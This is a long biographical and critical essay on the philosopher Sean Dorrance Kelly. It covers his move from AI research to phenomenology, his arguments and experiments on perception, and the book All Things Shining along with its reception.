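# Sean Dorrance Kelly: career and philosophical work

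## From mathematics to philosophy: Brown, Berkeley, Stanford and Princeton

Sean Dorrance Kelly is an American philosopher who works on phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience, and on the philosophy of mind and perception. He holds the Teresa G. and Ferdinand F. Martignetti chair of philosophy at Harvard University and has led its Division of Arts and Humanities since July 2024. The Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences' *Sean Kelly* lists his full title as Bae Family Dean of Arts and Humanities. Harvard also gave him a College Professorship, a distinction for undergraduate teaching, for 2021 to 2026. Outside the university he is best known for *All Things Shining* (2011), a bestseller on meaning in a secular age that he wrote with his former teacher Hubert Dreyfus.

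Kelly came to philosophy late, after first degrees in mathematics, computer science and cognitive science, and he began his doctorate in mathematical logic. He turned to philosophy because of a doubt about artificial intelligence, a field he had worked in as a student. Two Berkeley philosophers gave him the terms to express that doubt. One was Dreyfus, whose version of phenomenology has influenced most of what Kelly has written since.

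### Phenomenology and what Dreyfus taught

A phenomenologist asks what an experience is like for the person who has it, and how things in the world appear in it, before asking what produces it in the brain. Edmund Husserl began the movement by investigating how consciousness can be about something, a property philosophers call intentionality. Martin Heidegger, in *Being and Time* (1927), started from practical involvement rather than consciousness, arguing that people are mostly busy with tools, tasks and one another and are only sometimes detached observers. Maurice Merleau-Ponty made the living body central, because he thought its actions were directed at things in a different way from thoughts.

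Merleau-Ponty's idea is known as motor intentionality. In the abstract of a 2002 paper, reproduced on PhilPeople, Kelly explains it as one of two ways of understanding where a visible object is. One way can inform thought, so that a person could report a cup's position or reason about it. The other, motor intentionality, consists partly in the body's readiness to deal with the cup, and Merleau-Ponty held that no full description of it can leave out the body.

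Dreyfus introduced American students to these writers. He had met Heidegger, Merleau-Ponty and Jean-Paul Sartre during fellowships in Europe and found the conversations disappointing, as Kelly recounts in the Harvard Department of Philosophy's *In Memoriam* (2017), but he studied their books closely. He moved from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Berkeley in 1968. Kelly goes as far as to say that whatever access English-speaking philosophers have to Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty comes from Dreyfus's interpretation. Kelly was writing an obituary of his former teacher, but the American pragmatist Richard Rorty also said that his own acquaintance with European philosophy came almost entirely from Dreyfus.

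In the University of California Academic Senate's *In Memoriam* (2020), Dreyfus's Berkeley colleague Hans Sluga summarized this reading of Heidegger as holding that practical engagement with the world comes before conceptual understanding, and that knowing how to do something comes before knowing that something is the case. Dreyfus concluded that philosophy should give the body priority over the mind. He also believed that he could separate Heidegger's philosophical insights cleanly from his politics, but Sluga was less sure.

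Skilful coping is Dreyfus's name for practised action that proceeds without deliberation or explicit rules. He contrasted it with a view of action that he traced to Descartes, set out in Prospect's *Hubert L Dreyfus (1927-2017)* (2017), in which the mind represents the world, weighs the options against its desires and decides what to do, and the body then carries out the decision. If people acted this way, building artificial intelligence would mean finding the representations and rules and programming a computer with them. Dreyfus answered with an account of how adults learn in five stages, from novice through advanced beginner, competence and proficiency to expertise. A learner driver may need a rule for when to change gear. On his account, an expert driver uses neither rules nor representations, and a basketball player who starts to think about dribbling will dribble worse. According to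 First Things' *A Life of Being-in-the-World*, he thought practical wisdom might work the same way, with a wise person seeing what a situation calls for without reasoning towards it.

The fact that no rule comes to an expert's mind is good evidence about the expert's experience, but something rule-like may still go on outside awareness, and concepts may still be at work in action that involves no deliberation. In his later years, Dreyfus challenged John McDowell, who holds that concepts shape both perception and action, on this last point (The Brains Blog, *In Memoriam*, 2017). Kelly sided with Dreyfus, his teacher, and in a joint 2007 paper they took the strong position that the mind contains no beliefs at all while a person is coping. They were criticizing heterophenomenology, Daniel Dennett's method of studying consciousness from the outside by treating people's reports as a record of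 their beliefs, which they argued leads researchers to attribute beliefs where there are none. A defender of Dennett could reply that a driver who brakes for a child surely believes that there is a child in the road, and would say so if asked.

### Out of mathematics

Kelly received two degrees from Brown University in 1989, a bachelor's with honours in mathematics and computer science and a master's in cognitive and linguistic sciences. His master's thesis was titled "Computation in multi-layered neural networks", according to his curriculum vitae, last updated in February 2022. These networks are layers of simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells, that pass signals to one another. In his fourth year of college he proved several theorems about what they can compute, and Brown awarded him the master's degree for that work, according to the Harvard Gazette's *I want to know what it is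 to be a human being* (2007). He spent the following summer on a fellowship in complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute and the Los Alamos laboratories.

He was good at this and enjoyed parts of it. In an interview with Legg (2013), *Professor Sean Dorrance Kelly #25*, he described the pleasure of the moment of finding a solution. But he had gone into artificial intelligence expecting to study what makes human beings intelligent. Writing supposedly intelligent programs taught him nothing about that, though he could not say why.

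After Brown, Kelly was a doctoral student in Berkeley's Group in Logic and Methodology of Science from 1989 to 1992. He studied set theory, which deals with collections and infinity and provides a foundation for most of mathematics, and model theory, which examines the structures that make the sentences of a formal language true. But he told the Harvard Gazette, "I didn't feel I was learning what I wanted to learn."

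Hopi Hoekstra, the dean of Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, gave a slightly different account when she announced Kelly's deanship in 2024. In the faculty's *New Dean of Arts and Humanities*, she wrote that teaching phenomenology and the philosophy of mind at Berkeley set him on his path, and that he took time to study languages before transferring to the philosophy programme. The two accounts are compatible, since one concerns why he left logic and the other what attracted him to philosophy. But Hoekstra's account doesn't quite match the dates of his teaching. Kelly was a teaching assistant for calculus in 1989 and 1990. While still a logic student, he also assisted in a course on existentialism in 1990 and one on philosophy and literature in 1991, but his first courses on Heidegger and on the philosophy of mind came in 1994 and 1995. Either Hoekstra combined events from several years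 or she counted existentialism, which draws on Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty, as phenomenology.

His papers at the annual Berkeley-Stanford graduate philosophy conference show the same shift. He spoke on Aristotle and the relation between logic and metaphysics in 1993, Hilary Putnam's theory of meaning in 1994, Nietzsche in 1995, and Fichte and Heidegger in 1996.

### Two advisers who disagreed

Berkeley had two famous critics of artificial intelligence, Dreyfus and John Searle. In *Closing the Gap*, Kelly (2005) calls them his two advisers in graduate school and the main reasons he entered philosophy. Searle's Chinese Room argument had attracted him. Searle argued that a person who knows no Chinese could follow a rulebook for matching Chinese symbols and produce sensible answers without understanding any of them, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding. Dreyfus's objection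 was older and broader. In a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, he had compared research on artificial intelligence to alchemy, whose early successes hid that its basic approach was wrong.

Kelly felt that he understood Searle's arguments but that they did not answer his own question. "I could never understand what he was saying," he told Legg about Dreyfus, but each time he challenged Dreyfus, he learned something from the conversation that followed. This fits other accounts of Dreyfus's teaching, which report that he refused to teach any text he thought he already understood well enough and asked his students to help him with what he did not understand.

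By 1996 Kelly was writing about his teacher Dreyfus's critique of artificial intelligence research. *Existential Phenomenology and Cognitive Science*, which he published with Mark Wrathall, starts from the assumptions Dreyfus had found in that research. One was that the mind works like a digital computer, by manipulating symbols. A weaker one was that programs can formalise human thought, however the mind itself works.

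Kelly's two advisers also argued with each other over how far phenomenology can go, and *Closing the Gap* is his attempt to settle part of that dispute. Searle had observed that if someone really sees a truck, the truck must be causing the visual experience. He built this requirement into the content of the experience, meaning how the experience presents the world. Dreyfus and Dagfinn Føllesdal objected that nobody who sees a truck also experiences it as the cause of their seeing it.

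Searle replied by imagining someone who can visualise a yellow Volkswagen so well that it matches a seen one in every visual detail. She would still feel that she was producing the imagined car herself. Searle concluded that seeing the car must include a sense that the car is causing the experience. Kelly accepts the example but rejects the inference. He argues that the example shows at most that seeing does not feel like something we cause, which is much weaker than feeling that the car causes it.

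At other times, Kelly reports, Searle seems to concede that phenomenology cannot reveal the causal requirement, and to conclude that phenomenology is inadequate. Kelly thinks this contradicts Searle's view that nothing can belong to the content of a mental state unless it is in principle accessible to consciousness, because nobody could experience the requirement. The objection applies only where Searle makes this concession, which he does not do in the Volkswagen example. Kelly's solution is to keep the causal requirement as a condition on what counts as seeing rather than hallucinating, but to remove it from the content. Dreyfus is then right about what experience contains, and Searle can still claim that phenomenology alone cannot fully explain how perception differs from other states of mind.

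Kelly received his PhD in philosophy in 1998. In the 2017 obituary, he counts himself among the doctoral students Dreyfus "supervised and mentored". During his last year at Berkeley, he gave the same talk, "On What We See: The Phenomenology and Analysis of Perception", at Berkeley, Yale, Union College, West Virginia University and Reed College.

### Stanford, Princeton and the move to Harvard

| Years | Institution | Post |
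|---|---|---|
| 1998–99 | Stanford University | Lecturer in Philosophy and the Humanities |
| 1999–2006 | Princeton University | Assistant Professor of Philosophy |
| 2004 | École Normale Supérieure, Paris | Visiting professor, department of cognitive studies |
| 2004 | Institut Jean Nicod, Paris | Visiting researcher |
| 2006–14 | Harvard University | Professor of Philosophy |
| 2014– | Harvard University | Martignetti Professor of Philosophy |

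Stanford offered Kelly a three-year humanities fellowship. He taught there for one year, on the humanities from 1300 to the present and on philosophy and art, and declined the other two years when he went to Princeton.

His first book, *The Relevance of Phenomenology to the Philosophy of Language and Mind* (Kelly, 2001), appeared soon afterwards. It takes up three problems that analytic philosophers had mostly discussed without phenomenology: the content of perception, thoughts that pick out an object by pointing to it, and what holds the parts of a proposition together so that it is more than a list. The last chapter, on motor intentionality and the science of skilful action, shares its title with his contribution to a collection of essays in Dreyfus's honour.

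At Princeton, Kelly worked alongside neuroscientists from the start. He became an affiliated investigator at the Center for the Study of Brain, Mind, and Behavior in 1999 and an associated faculty member in neuroscience in 2001. For two years he also ran a colloquium on the mind with Michael Berry, a neuroscientist in the molecular biology department. A senior fellowship from the McDonnell project in philosophy and the neurosciences supported him from 2000 to 2005. At the project's meetings in British Columbia, he spoke on what philosophers might learn about seeing and acting from disorders of vision.

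He also returned to neural networks after leaving computer science, now drawing on phenomenology. In a 2000 paper with Donald Borrett and Hon Kwan, he argued that models in cognitive science wrongly assume that people experience the objects they look at or reach for as fully determinate. The three proposed recurrent networks, in which signals loop back through the system, as a better model of simple perception and movement.

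Princeton named him a Jonathan Edwards Bicentennial Preceptor for 2002 to 2005. He won a Guggenheim Fellowship for 2003–04 and deferred it for a year. His graduate seminars covered perceptual content, consciousness and *Being and Time*. He was the main supervisor of Chris Mole's dissertation on attention, finished in 2005. The two later wrote a paper questioning the evidence that monkeys have blindsight, the ability to respond to things one is not aware of seeing.

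In 2006, Kelly went directly from an assistant professorship to a full professorship at Harvard. That autumn he taught a course on existentialism in literature and film, a subject he had first taught on his own ten years earlier as a graduate instructor at Berkeley. He also opened a small laboratory for experiments on perception, the first run by a philosopher at Harvard since William James.

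## What we see: Kelly's arguments and experiments on perception

Much of Kelly's early work on perception concerns whether people can see more than they have concepts for. The Oxford philosopher Gareth Evans raised the question in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), where he argued that experience is more fine-grained than thought. For example, most people can tell apart many more greens than they have concepts for. If Evans was right, experience has non-conceptual content, meaning content that a person can experience without having the concepts needed to describe it.

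John McDowell replied in *Mind and World* (1994) that Evans had considered only general concepts, such as lime or chartreuse. Someone looking at a paint sample can also think "that shade", and with the sample in view those words express a concept exactly as specific as the shade she sees. Philosophers call this a demonstrative concept because it works by pointing to something present. On McDowell's view, people can form such a concept for every colour they see.

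McDowell wanted to explain how experience can justify beliefs, as did Bill Brewer, who developed the view further in *Perception and Reason* (1999). Neither started from what seeing is like. Both held that only something with conceptual content can justify anything, so they have to show that the content of experience must be conceptual, not merely that it is.

### Two paint chips

Kelly's argument against them, in *Demonstrative Concepts and Experience* (2001), runs roughly as follows:

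1. A person has a demonstrative concept of a shade only if she can reliably re-identify the shade after a break, however short, in which she does not see it.
2. A person can see the difference between two shades and still be unable to re-identify them.
3. Her experiences of the two shades then have different contents, although she lacks the demonstrative concepts that would mark the difference.
4. So demonstrative concepts cannot capture the content of every experience, and it is reasonable to think that some of this content is non-conceptual.

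Suppose someone choosing paint holds two similar green chips side by side. She sees that they differ and prefers the one on the left. Then she drops them and can't tell which one she preferred. Kelly imagines a stricter version in which an examiner shows her the left-hand chip by itself ten times, each time asking whether it is the colour that was on her left. She answers yes five times and no five times. Her experiences of the two chips must have differed, or she could not have told them apart so consistently when they were side by side. But if having a concept of a shade requires being able to re-identify it, she never had a concept of the left-hand shade, even while she was looking at it.

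Kelly took the re-identification requirement from his opponents. McDowell says "that shade" expresses a concept because the person gains an ability to recognise the shade, and this ability outlasts the experience, if only briefly. He and Brewer think a thought needs some distance from whatever makes it true. This idea draws on Wittgenstein's example of a person who says he knows how tall he is and puts his hand on top of his head to prove it.

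Kelly doubts that this is a good reason. While he is looking at a shade of red, he can judge that it is darker than a McIntosh apple and lighter than a red Burgundy, whether or not he would recognize it later. He accepts the requirement because of a different example. A man can always tell a triangle from a square, but when he sees the same triangle ten times, he says only half the time that it is the shape he saw earlier on his left. Kelly thinks we would have to conclude that the man does not know what that shape is, and so cannot have the concept "that shape".

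Philippe Chuard rejects the requirement in *Demonstrative concepts without reidentification* (2006). Kelly's own remark about the apple and the Burgundy supports him, since if someone can compare a colour and reason about it while it is in view, the colour already seems to be part of her thoughts. The triangle example is also less decisive than Kelly suggests. The man could count the triangle's corners while looking at it, and saying that he has a terrible memory seems at least as natural as saying that he has no concept of the shape.

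But McDowell used the requirement to explain why "that shade" expresses a concept at all, so if he gives it up, he needs another explanation. Kelly's argument therefore weakens McDowell's version of the view more than it weakens the general claim that experience is conceptual.

Kelly discusses several other replies, including that nobody could see colours without having some memory for them. He answers that how well people remember shades is a question for experiment, and even a favourable result would show only that experience happens to be conceptual. He admits that he is not entirely sure how to answer a suggestion from the philosopher Mark Okrent. Okrent suggests that the person choosing paint might have a single experience, of *that difference* between the chips, and that one demonstrative concept covers it. Kelly considers running the argument again with differences between pairs of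 colours, but notices that Okrent's reply would apply there too.

### Colour in its setting

Kelly published a second argument the same year, in *The Non-conceptual Content of Perceptual Experience* (2001). It begins with a criticism of Christopher Peacocke, who also believed in non-conceptual content. Peacocke had argued that demonstrative concepts are too fine to match experience, because "that shade", "that red" and "that scarlet" are different concepts that could all apply to one experience of a scarf. Kelly replied that someone who is grouping the scarf with other red things may see its colour differently from someone who is grouping it with scarlet things, in which case the concepts would be about as fine as the experiences.

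Kelly argues that demonstrative concepts such as "that colour" are too coarse to capture how a colour looks, because its look depends on its situation. He sees his office wall as the same white all over, although one part gets less light and looks dimmer. This is an example of perceptual constancy, which means seeing an object's colour, size or shape as stable while the light, distance or angle changes. Since the colour is the same throughout, "that colour" applies equally to the bright and dim parts and can't capture the difference he sees between them.

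The look of a colour also depends on the object that has it. Kelly borrows an example from Merleau-Ponty, who wrote that the blue of a carpet would be a different blue if it were not a woolly blue. A person could see a carpet and a shiny steel ball as the same colour and still reasonably wonder whether they are the same colour. Measuring the light they reflect would settle the question, but it would not reveal what the original experience was like.

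McDowell could combine several concepts, as in "that colour, on that carpet, in that light". Kelly replies that the relevant features of the surroundings may be endless and change from one situation to the next. His reply seems too quick, because "in that light" might pick out the whole setting without listing its features, just as "that shade" picks out a colour without naming it.

Kelly's two papers are also in tension. In *Demonstrative Concepts and Experience* he lets "that shade" refer to the shade as the person experiences it, so its reference changes as fog clears around a paint chip. Otherwise, he says, McDowell would be wrong for trivial reasons. But the office-wall argument works only if "that colour" refers to the colour of the wall itself, however it looks.

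Peacocke replied in the same issue of the journal, in *Phenomenology and Nonconceptual Content* (2001). He argued that colour constancy and situation dependence pose no difficulty for the view that all experience is conceptual. He thought the stronger case for non-conceptual content came partly from animals, which perceive the world but may lack human concepts.

Kelly returned to constancy in *Seeing Things in Merleau-Ponty* (2004) and in a 2010 essay on the normative nature of perception. In his reading of Merleau-Ponty, we see a thing partly by sensing how far our view of it falls short of the best one. A person looking at the dim part of the wall feels that the light is too weak to show the colour well. The wall's real white is the standard by which she senses this, rather than something she infers after seeing a grey patch.

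Merleau-Ponty compared this to looking at a picture in a gallery. Each picture has a best viewing distance, and a visitor who stands too close or too far away feels drawn to move. The best view of a solid object would show it from everywhere at once. No viewer can have that view, but Kelly thinks people still experience each actual view as partial.

This also helps explain the paper on Dennett that he wrote with Dreyfus. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, they argued that beliefs cannot capture the normative side of perceiving. The belief that the wall is white is either true or false, whereas a view of the wall can be better or worse.

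Samantha Matherne objects to Kelly's interpretation in *Merleau-Ponty on Style as the Key to Perceptual Presence and Constancy* (2017). She agrees that norms matter to Merleau-Ponty but thinks Kelly overlooks the role of style, the characteristic way a thing's features fit together. On her reading, an object looks constant because people recognise its style as its appearance changes, much as they recognise someone's handwriting on paper and on a blackboard.

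Another difficulty for Kelly's account is that the best view depends on what the viewer wants to know. Light from the side is good for finding scratches on a ring but may be bad for judging its colour. Kelly would have to say which purpose sets the standard, or allow that there are several standards.

### The tilted penny

The same puzzle arises for shape. Alva Noë argued in *Action in Perception* (2004) that a round plate seen from an angle looks both round and elliptical. The ellipse is the plate's perspectival shape, the outline a painter would draw on a flat canvas. Kelly agreed that people can see the ellipse if they try, but he denied that they normally see both shapes at once. When he concentrates on either shape, the other disappears from his experience. He compared this to the drawing that can look like a duck or a rabbit.

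Kelly tested the idea in his Harvard laboratory by studying whether someone looking at a tilted penny experiences the circle and the ellipse at once. The laboratory ran from 2006 to 2012 and occupied 300 square feet of Vanserg Hall, where he and a team of graduate students worked on what he described to the Harvard Gazette as "very tiny questions".

The method was shape priming, in which seeing a shape can make people quicker to judge similar shapes soon afterwards. Participants saw a picture of a penny at an angle and then judged the similarity of pairs of figures, including two circles or two ellipses. If Noë was right, the penny should have helped with the ellipses at least as much as with the circles. Kelly predicted that it would help only with the circles. His preliminary results, quoted in Schwenkler and Weksler's *Are Perspectival Shapes Seen or Imagined?* (2019), were a 10% facilitation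 for circles and no effect for ellipses.

Kelly published these results only in preliminary form, in *Content and Constancy* (2008), his contribution to a symposium on Noë's book. His publication list on PhilPeople includes no full report of the experiment.

Schwenkler and Weksler argue that no result of the experiment could have settled the question. If the penny had primed ellipses, the cause might have been an early stage of visual processing that never reaches consciousness, as Kelly acknowledged. The lack of priming does not show that the ellipse was missing from experience either. In other studies, a briefly shown picture sped up later judgments only when it resembled the target in a way that mattered to the task, and Kelly's task did not require participants to notice the penny's perspectival shape.

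They also suggest that people may imagine the ellipse rather than see it, as people imagine the lines between stars in a constellation. If so, Kelly and Noë would both be wrong.

Jorge Morales, Axel Bax and Chaz Firestone approached the question differently in *Sustained Representation of Perspectival Shape* (2020). They showed people two coins at once and asked them to pick out the elliptical one as quickly as possible. The other coin was circular and either faced the viewer or was turned so that it projected an ellipse onto the eye. In nine experiments, people took longer to find the elliptical coin when the circular one was turned. The researchers concluded that the turned circular coin and the elliptical coin look alike in some way, just as a red square is harder to find among red triangles because they share its colour.

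The result surprised the team, which had thought the objective shape would completely outweigh the viewer's perspective, Firestone said in Medical Xpress' *'Philosophy lab test' finds objective vision impossible* (2020). Kelly had made much the same prediction.

Alternatively, people may have needed more time to work out the real shape of a turned coin. Morales and Firestone, in *Empirical Evidence for Perspectival Similarity* (2023), describe how the team tried to rule this out. In one experiment, participants had to look for a full second before answering. In others, they sat in front of real wooden coins for nearly half an hour, after showing that they could identify every shape perfectly without time pressure. In one of the experiments with real coins, they chose correctly 98.4% of the time when the circle faced them and 97.2% when it was turned, but the turned circle still slowed them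 down.

Critics were not satisfied. Paul Linton (2021) suggested that the real shape of the turned coin might still have been harder to see. The team ran a tenth experiment at a distance that earlier research had found best for judging shape with two eyes, and the delay remained. Johannes Burge and Tyler Burge (2022) raised three further objections:

| Burge and Burge's objection | Morales and Firestone's answer |
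|---|---|
| People also made more mistakes with the turned circle. | If the turned circle resembles an ellipse, people should mistake it for one more often. |
| Turning a coin changes its shading and exposes its rim. | These differences should make the coin easier to tell from an ellipse. |
| The cues to a turned coin's real shape may be weaker. | This would be a real problem, but the delay remained when people had plenty of time and real coins to look at. |

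The answers to the first two objections are convincing. The third objection is harder to dismiss, and Morales and Firestone say their results do not fully settle it.

Even if they are right about the resemblance, people may not be conscious of it. Henke and Weksler take up this question in a further reply, *(Un)conscious Perspectival Shape and Attention Guidance in Visual Search*. An ellipse that the visual system registers unconsciously could still draw a person's attention to the wrong coin.

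These experiments do not refute Kelly. He denied that people normally experience both shapes together, and a slower response does not show that they do. The participants were also looking for an ellipse, so elliptical shapes were relevant to their task in a way they were not to Kelly's. But his own experiment now looks like weak support for his view, because it found no trace of the ellipse and ten larger experiments under different conditions all did.

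### Grasping and pointing

Kelly drew a different kind of evidence from Merleau-Ponty's idea of motor intentionality. Merleau-Ponty discussed Schneider, a German soldier who suffered a brain injury in the First World War. Schneider could easily grasp his nose, but when a doctor asked him to point to it, he could do so only if he was allowed to grasp it. This would be hard to explain if grasping and pointing relied on the same knowledge of where his nose was.

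Kelly connected this with later research on a patient known as D.F., whose brain damage left her unable to recognise shapes by sight. She could not turn a card to match the angle of a slot, but she turned it correctly when she reached out to post it through. Kelly took such cases to support Merleau-Ponty's claim that a person can understand where something is by being ready to deal with it, without being able to use that understanding in thought.

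In his 2002 paper on Merleau-Ponty and the body, he also argued that this understanding has a different logical structure from belief. Someone can believe, hope or doubt that a cup is on the table, and these are different attitudes to the same content. Kelly thinks that attitude and content cannot be separated in this way when a person reaches for the cup, because her understanding of where it is cannot be detached from her readiness to pick it up.

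The patients show that brain damage can affect one ability and spare the other, but not that Kelly has described the spared ability correctly. A cognitive scientist could say that D.F.'s brain unconsciously calculates the slot's angle and uses the result to guide her hand, and that the hand's readiness involves no special kind of understanding. Kelly's case against this explanation depends more on his description of what reaching is like than on the patients.

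Kelly was more sceptical about evidence from brain damage in his 2006 paper with Chris Mole on blindsight. Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig had used two kinds of test to argue that monkeys with damaged visual areas have blindsight. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, Mole and Kelly pointed out that this conclusion follows only if the same sorts of stimuli were likely to reach consciousness in both tests.

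## Heidegger, the sacred and human creativity

On Kelly's account of perception, a visitor who stands too close to a picture feels drawn to step back to where she can see it better. His writing on how to live starts from a similar experience. He thinks that people at their best feel that a situation calls for something and respond without first deciding what matters in it. He and Dreyfus built *All Things Shining* (2011), Kelly's first book for a general audience, on this idea.

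### What matters after the death of God

When Nietzsche wrote that God was dead, he meant that belief in God no longer gave European life a shared foundation. In *The shining and the shiny*, an interview with Nathan Schneider for The Immanent Frame, Kelly borrows Nietzsche's test for the sacred: something is sacred if a culture does not allow people to laugh at it. People in the modern West can be ironic about almost anything.

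Many people still believe in God, but Kelly follows the philosopher Charles Taylor in thinking that belief now plays a different role. A believer today has to take seriously the possibility that someone of another faith, or none, is living an admirable life. Kelly counts this as progress over the religious wars. But it also means believers can't take their idea of a good life from their religion alone.

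Kelly warns of nihilism, the state in which nothing seems to matter more than anything else. He thinks people cannot give their own lives meaning by choosing what to value, as a common modern answer holds, because deciding that something will matter does not make it matter. Someone who takes up the piano only to give her life a purpose may practise every day and still not care about playing.

Dreyfus and Kelly took their historical approach to the problem from Heidegger. He held that each period has its own understanding of what things are, which people absorb from shared practices. Medieval Christians, for example, encountered the world as God's creation. If he was right, people can look to earlier periods for ways of finding things important that modern life has pushed aside. Michael Roth, the president of Wesleyan University, called Dreyfus and Kelly's book "an Americanized version of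 Heidegger's narrative", according to a reader's comment on Bradley's *Shining On* (2011).

### From Homer to Melville

Dreyfus and Kelly begin with Homer. When a hero in the *Odyssey* does something extraordinary, Homer usually describes a god at work in it, and when people behave badly, they have often driven the gods away. Dreyfus and Kelly read these gods as moods that take hold of people and show them what matters. A person under Aphrodite's influence, for example, notices beauty and desire.

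Kelly thinks Homer was right that people acting at their best don't feel that they are the source of what they do, though he says it would be silly to claim that Athena exists. He compares this to the experience of the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who worked on a problem for days and then found the answer when he was not thinking about it. Kelly's view is close to Dreyfus's account of skilful coping, but Kelly adds that the excellence comes to the person as something given.

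The added claim needs more support. In *Closing the Gap*, Kelly criticised Searle for inferring "this feels like something the object causes" from "this does not feel like something I cause". He seems to make a similar inference here. Poincaré may not have felt that he produced the answer, but it doesn't follow that he felt something else giving it to him. Even if he did, the most likely explanation is that his brain had kept working on the problem. Kelly can reply that he is describing the experience, not its cause. He would then have to explain why the experience would still protect someone from nihilism once she believes that it all came from her own brain.

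The middle of the book is about how this openness was lost. Dreyfus and Kelly argue that from Plato onwards, Western writers increasingly described people as rational and autonomous, until autonomy became the main thing that defined them. Dante put Odysseus in hell, but he still agreed with Homer that people go wrong when they try to give their lives meaning by themselves. Kelly calls the sinners in Dante's lower hell "full autonomy freaks". The modern example is the novelist David Foster Wallace, who saw a "stomach-level sadness" in his generation. Dreyfus and Kelly admire his diagnosis but think he left individuals to find meaning by their own effort.

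Kelly and Hubert Dreyfus find a way back to the sacred in Melville's *Moby-Dick*. Captain Ahab cannot bear a world without one final meaning, and he pursues the white whale as if killing it would reveal that meaning. Ishmael, the narrator, was raised Presbyterian, but he befriends the cannibal Queequeg and comes to admire much in his way of life. Ahab dies in the hunt, and Ishmael survives by clinging to Queequeg's coffin.

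Dreyfus and Kelly call Ishmael's attitude polytheism, meaning that there are many admirable kinds of life and no single scale for ranking them. Kelly distinguishes this from relativism, because some lives may be objectively bad. He also says that a Christian can accept this polytheism and still hope that all good things fit together in a way nobody can yet understand. He objects only to Ahab's demand to understand now how they fit together.

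The book recommends two ways of being open to the sacred today, both with Greek names. *Physis* is the sudden exaltation that sweeps through a crowd during a great sporting moment or speech. *Poiesis* is the slower work of a craft, through which a person learns to see differences that matter. A wheelwright can tell which piece of wood will make a good wheel, and someone who takes care over her morning coffee can learn which beans, cup and company bring out the best in it.

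Kelly suggests that people can find out whether they care about a practice by asking whether their lives would be as full if they replaced it with another that served the same function. If a caffeine pill would do just as well, they do not care about making coffee. If the replacement seems wrong, they have found something worth learning to do better. Kelly also distinguishes shining things from shiny ones. Shiny things, which include much modern entertainment, attract people without effort and leave them less admirable.

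### The crowd at the rally

Shared exaltation is the dangerous part of this proposal, because crowds at Hitler's rallies felt it too. Heidegger joined the Nazi Party in 1933. It is hard to keep his insights separate from his politics, as Dreyfus hoped to do, when the insight is that people should let a shared mood carry them.

Dreyfus and Kelly discuss the rallies in the book and reply that people need a further skill, which they call meta-poiesis, to tell when to go along with a shared mood and when to walk away. Kelly told Schneider that no general rule can distinguish the two cases. A person has to learn to recognise the difference, as a wheelwright learns to recognise wood he should throw out.

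Kelly adds that staying away from all rallies can also do harm. He argues that the civil rights movement would probably not have changed the law without the many people who let Martin Luther King's speeches move them. This is a good answer to the view that detachment is always safe. But Schneider replied that people do not have to choose between exaltation and dispassionate reasoning, citing Dietrich Bonhoeffer, the German pastor who opposed Hitler passionately and also believed in one God and a universal morality. Kelly thought universalism might be beside the point, since even a universalist has to live among many good lives that seem not to fit together. That may be true, but it does not explain how to recognise an evil life, which was the question.

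The comparison with the wheelwright is also weaker than it looks, even if moral judgment, like many skills, cannot be reduced to rules. A wheelwright who chooses bad wood makes wheels that break, and an apprentice can find a good teacher by looking at the wheels. Someone in a cheering crowd has no such check, and by the time the results are clear it may be too late. Kelly, following Pascal, advises people who want to become open to the sacred to find others who already are and learn to do what they do. A young German who followed this advice among enthusiastic Nazis in 1934 would have become a more committed Nazi.

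Meta-poiesis therefore assumes a standard that it does not supply. Kelly says that King's movement changed things for the better, and that he keeps Homer at "a long arm's length" because Homer's society had slaves. Both judgments are right, but they rest on the idea that all people have equal standing rather than on skill at reading moods. That idea owes much to the universal morality of Christianity and the Enlightenment. Kelly could say that people learned slavery was wrong through long experience and argument, without deriving it from a principle. He would still need to explain what makes one trained response better than another, and he told Schneider that he and Dreyfus did not want to identify which lives are objectively bad.

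### The reviews and Garry Wills

Several reviewers of *All Things Shining* were glad that two philosophers had written it. The philosopher Susan Neiman, in a review excerpted in The Immanent Frame's *All Things Shining* (2011), observed that philosophy students learn early that an interest in the meaning of life is a professional risk. Ebels-Duggan (2011) commended Dreyfus and Kelly for taking up a subject that invites both pretension and silliness. She also noted their ambitious promise of deliverance from boredom, nihilism and despair.

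Others thought the book was superficial. O'Hear, in *Marilyn Monroe and Roger Federer in 'a wonderful world of sacred shining things'*, joked that its authors might not mind the word "shallow", since they approve of Nietzsche's praise for the Greeks as superficial "out of profundity". The historian Garry Wills called the book "inept and shallow" in an April 2011 review, quoted in The Immanent Frame's *All surface, no substance?* (2011).

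Dreyfus and Kelly answered in a letter, which The New York Review of Books (2011) printed with Wills's response on 26 May. They complained that Wills had attributed to them a view the book argues against, that each person must forge her own picture of the universe. They also denied having said that Homer's Greeks could not deliberate. They said they were asking what Homer thought people were like at their best, and that he thought a god was looking after such people.

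Wills replied that they had answered none of his specific charges. He had objected, for example, to their claims that Augustine was the first to join Christianity to Greek philosophy and that he discovered the inner life by watching Ambrose read silently. He searched the book for the passage in which Odysseus deliberates and found one that describes him as "busy despairing of his options", and he pointed out that despair leaves no room for choice.

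Dreyfus and Kelly were right about their basic premise, which Wills seriously misdescribed, but they were wrong to call the historical disputes irrelevant. A modern reader can learn from Homer whether or not Augustine came first. But their larger claim, that the modern age faces a unique threat of nihilism because it lost an openness that earlier ages had, depends on the history being roughly right.

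Wills also mocked what he called their wildest idea, that carefully brewed coffee protects people against Hitler rallies. This was unfair, because the book offers coffee as a small example of learning to care. But the book's argument does have a gap, because a person can become an excellent judge of coffee without becoming any better at judging politicians.

Commonweal published a more hesitant reaction. Its writer had not read the book and found Wills's attack witty, but could not understand why Charles Taylor had endorsed the book. After reading a response by Kelly, the writer decided that it deserved a proper look.

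### *The Proper Dignity of Human Being*

Kelly and Dreyfus planned a sequel on Christianity, focusing mainly on Pascal, Kierkegaard and Dostoevsky. Kelly told Legg in 2013 that its working title was *The Lofty Sway of the Dark* and that it was nowhere near finished. By 2022, his curriculum vitae listed it among projects that might never appear, and another book, *The Proper Dignity of Human Being*, as forthcoming from Harvard University Press.

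That book had not appeared by the summer of 2026. In June, Kelly still listed it under "Forthcoming" in *Publications*, his own list of works. In August, Harvard University's *Sean Dorrance Kelly* credited him with two books, *All Things Shining* and *The Relevance of Phenomenology to the Philosophy of Language and Mind*. However, he has described the forthcoming book's argument in essays and interviews.

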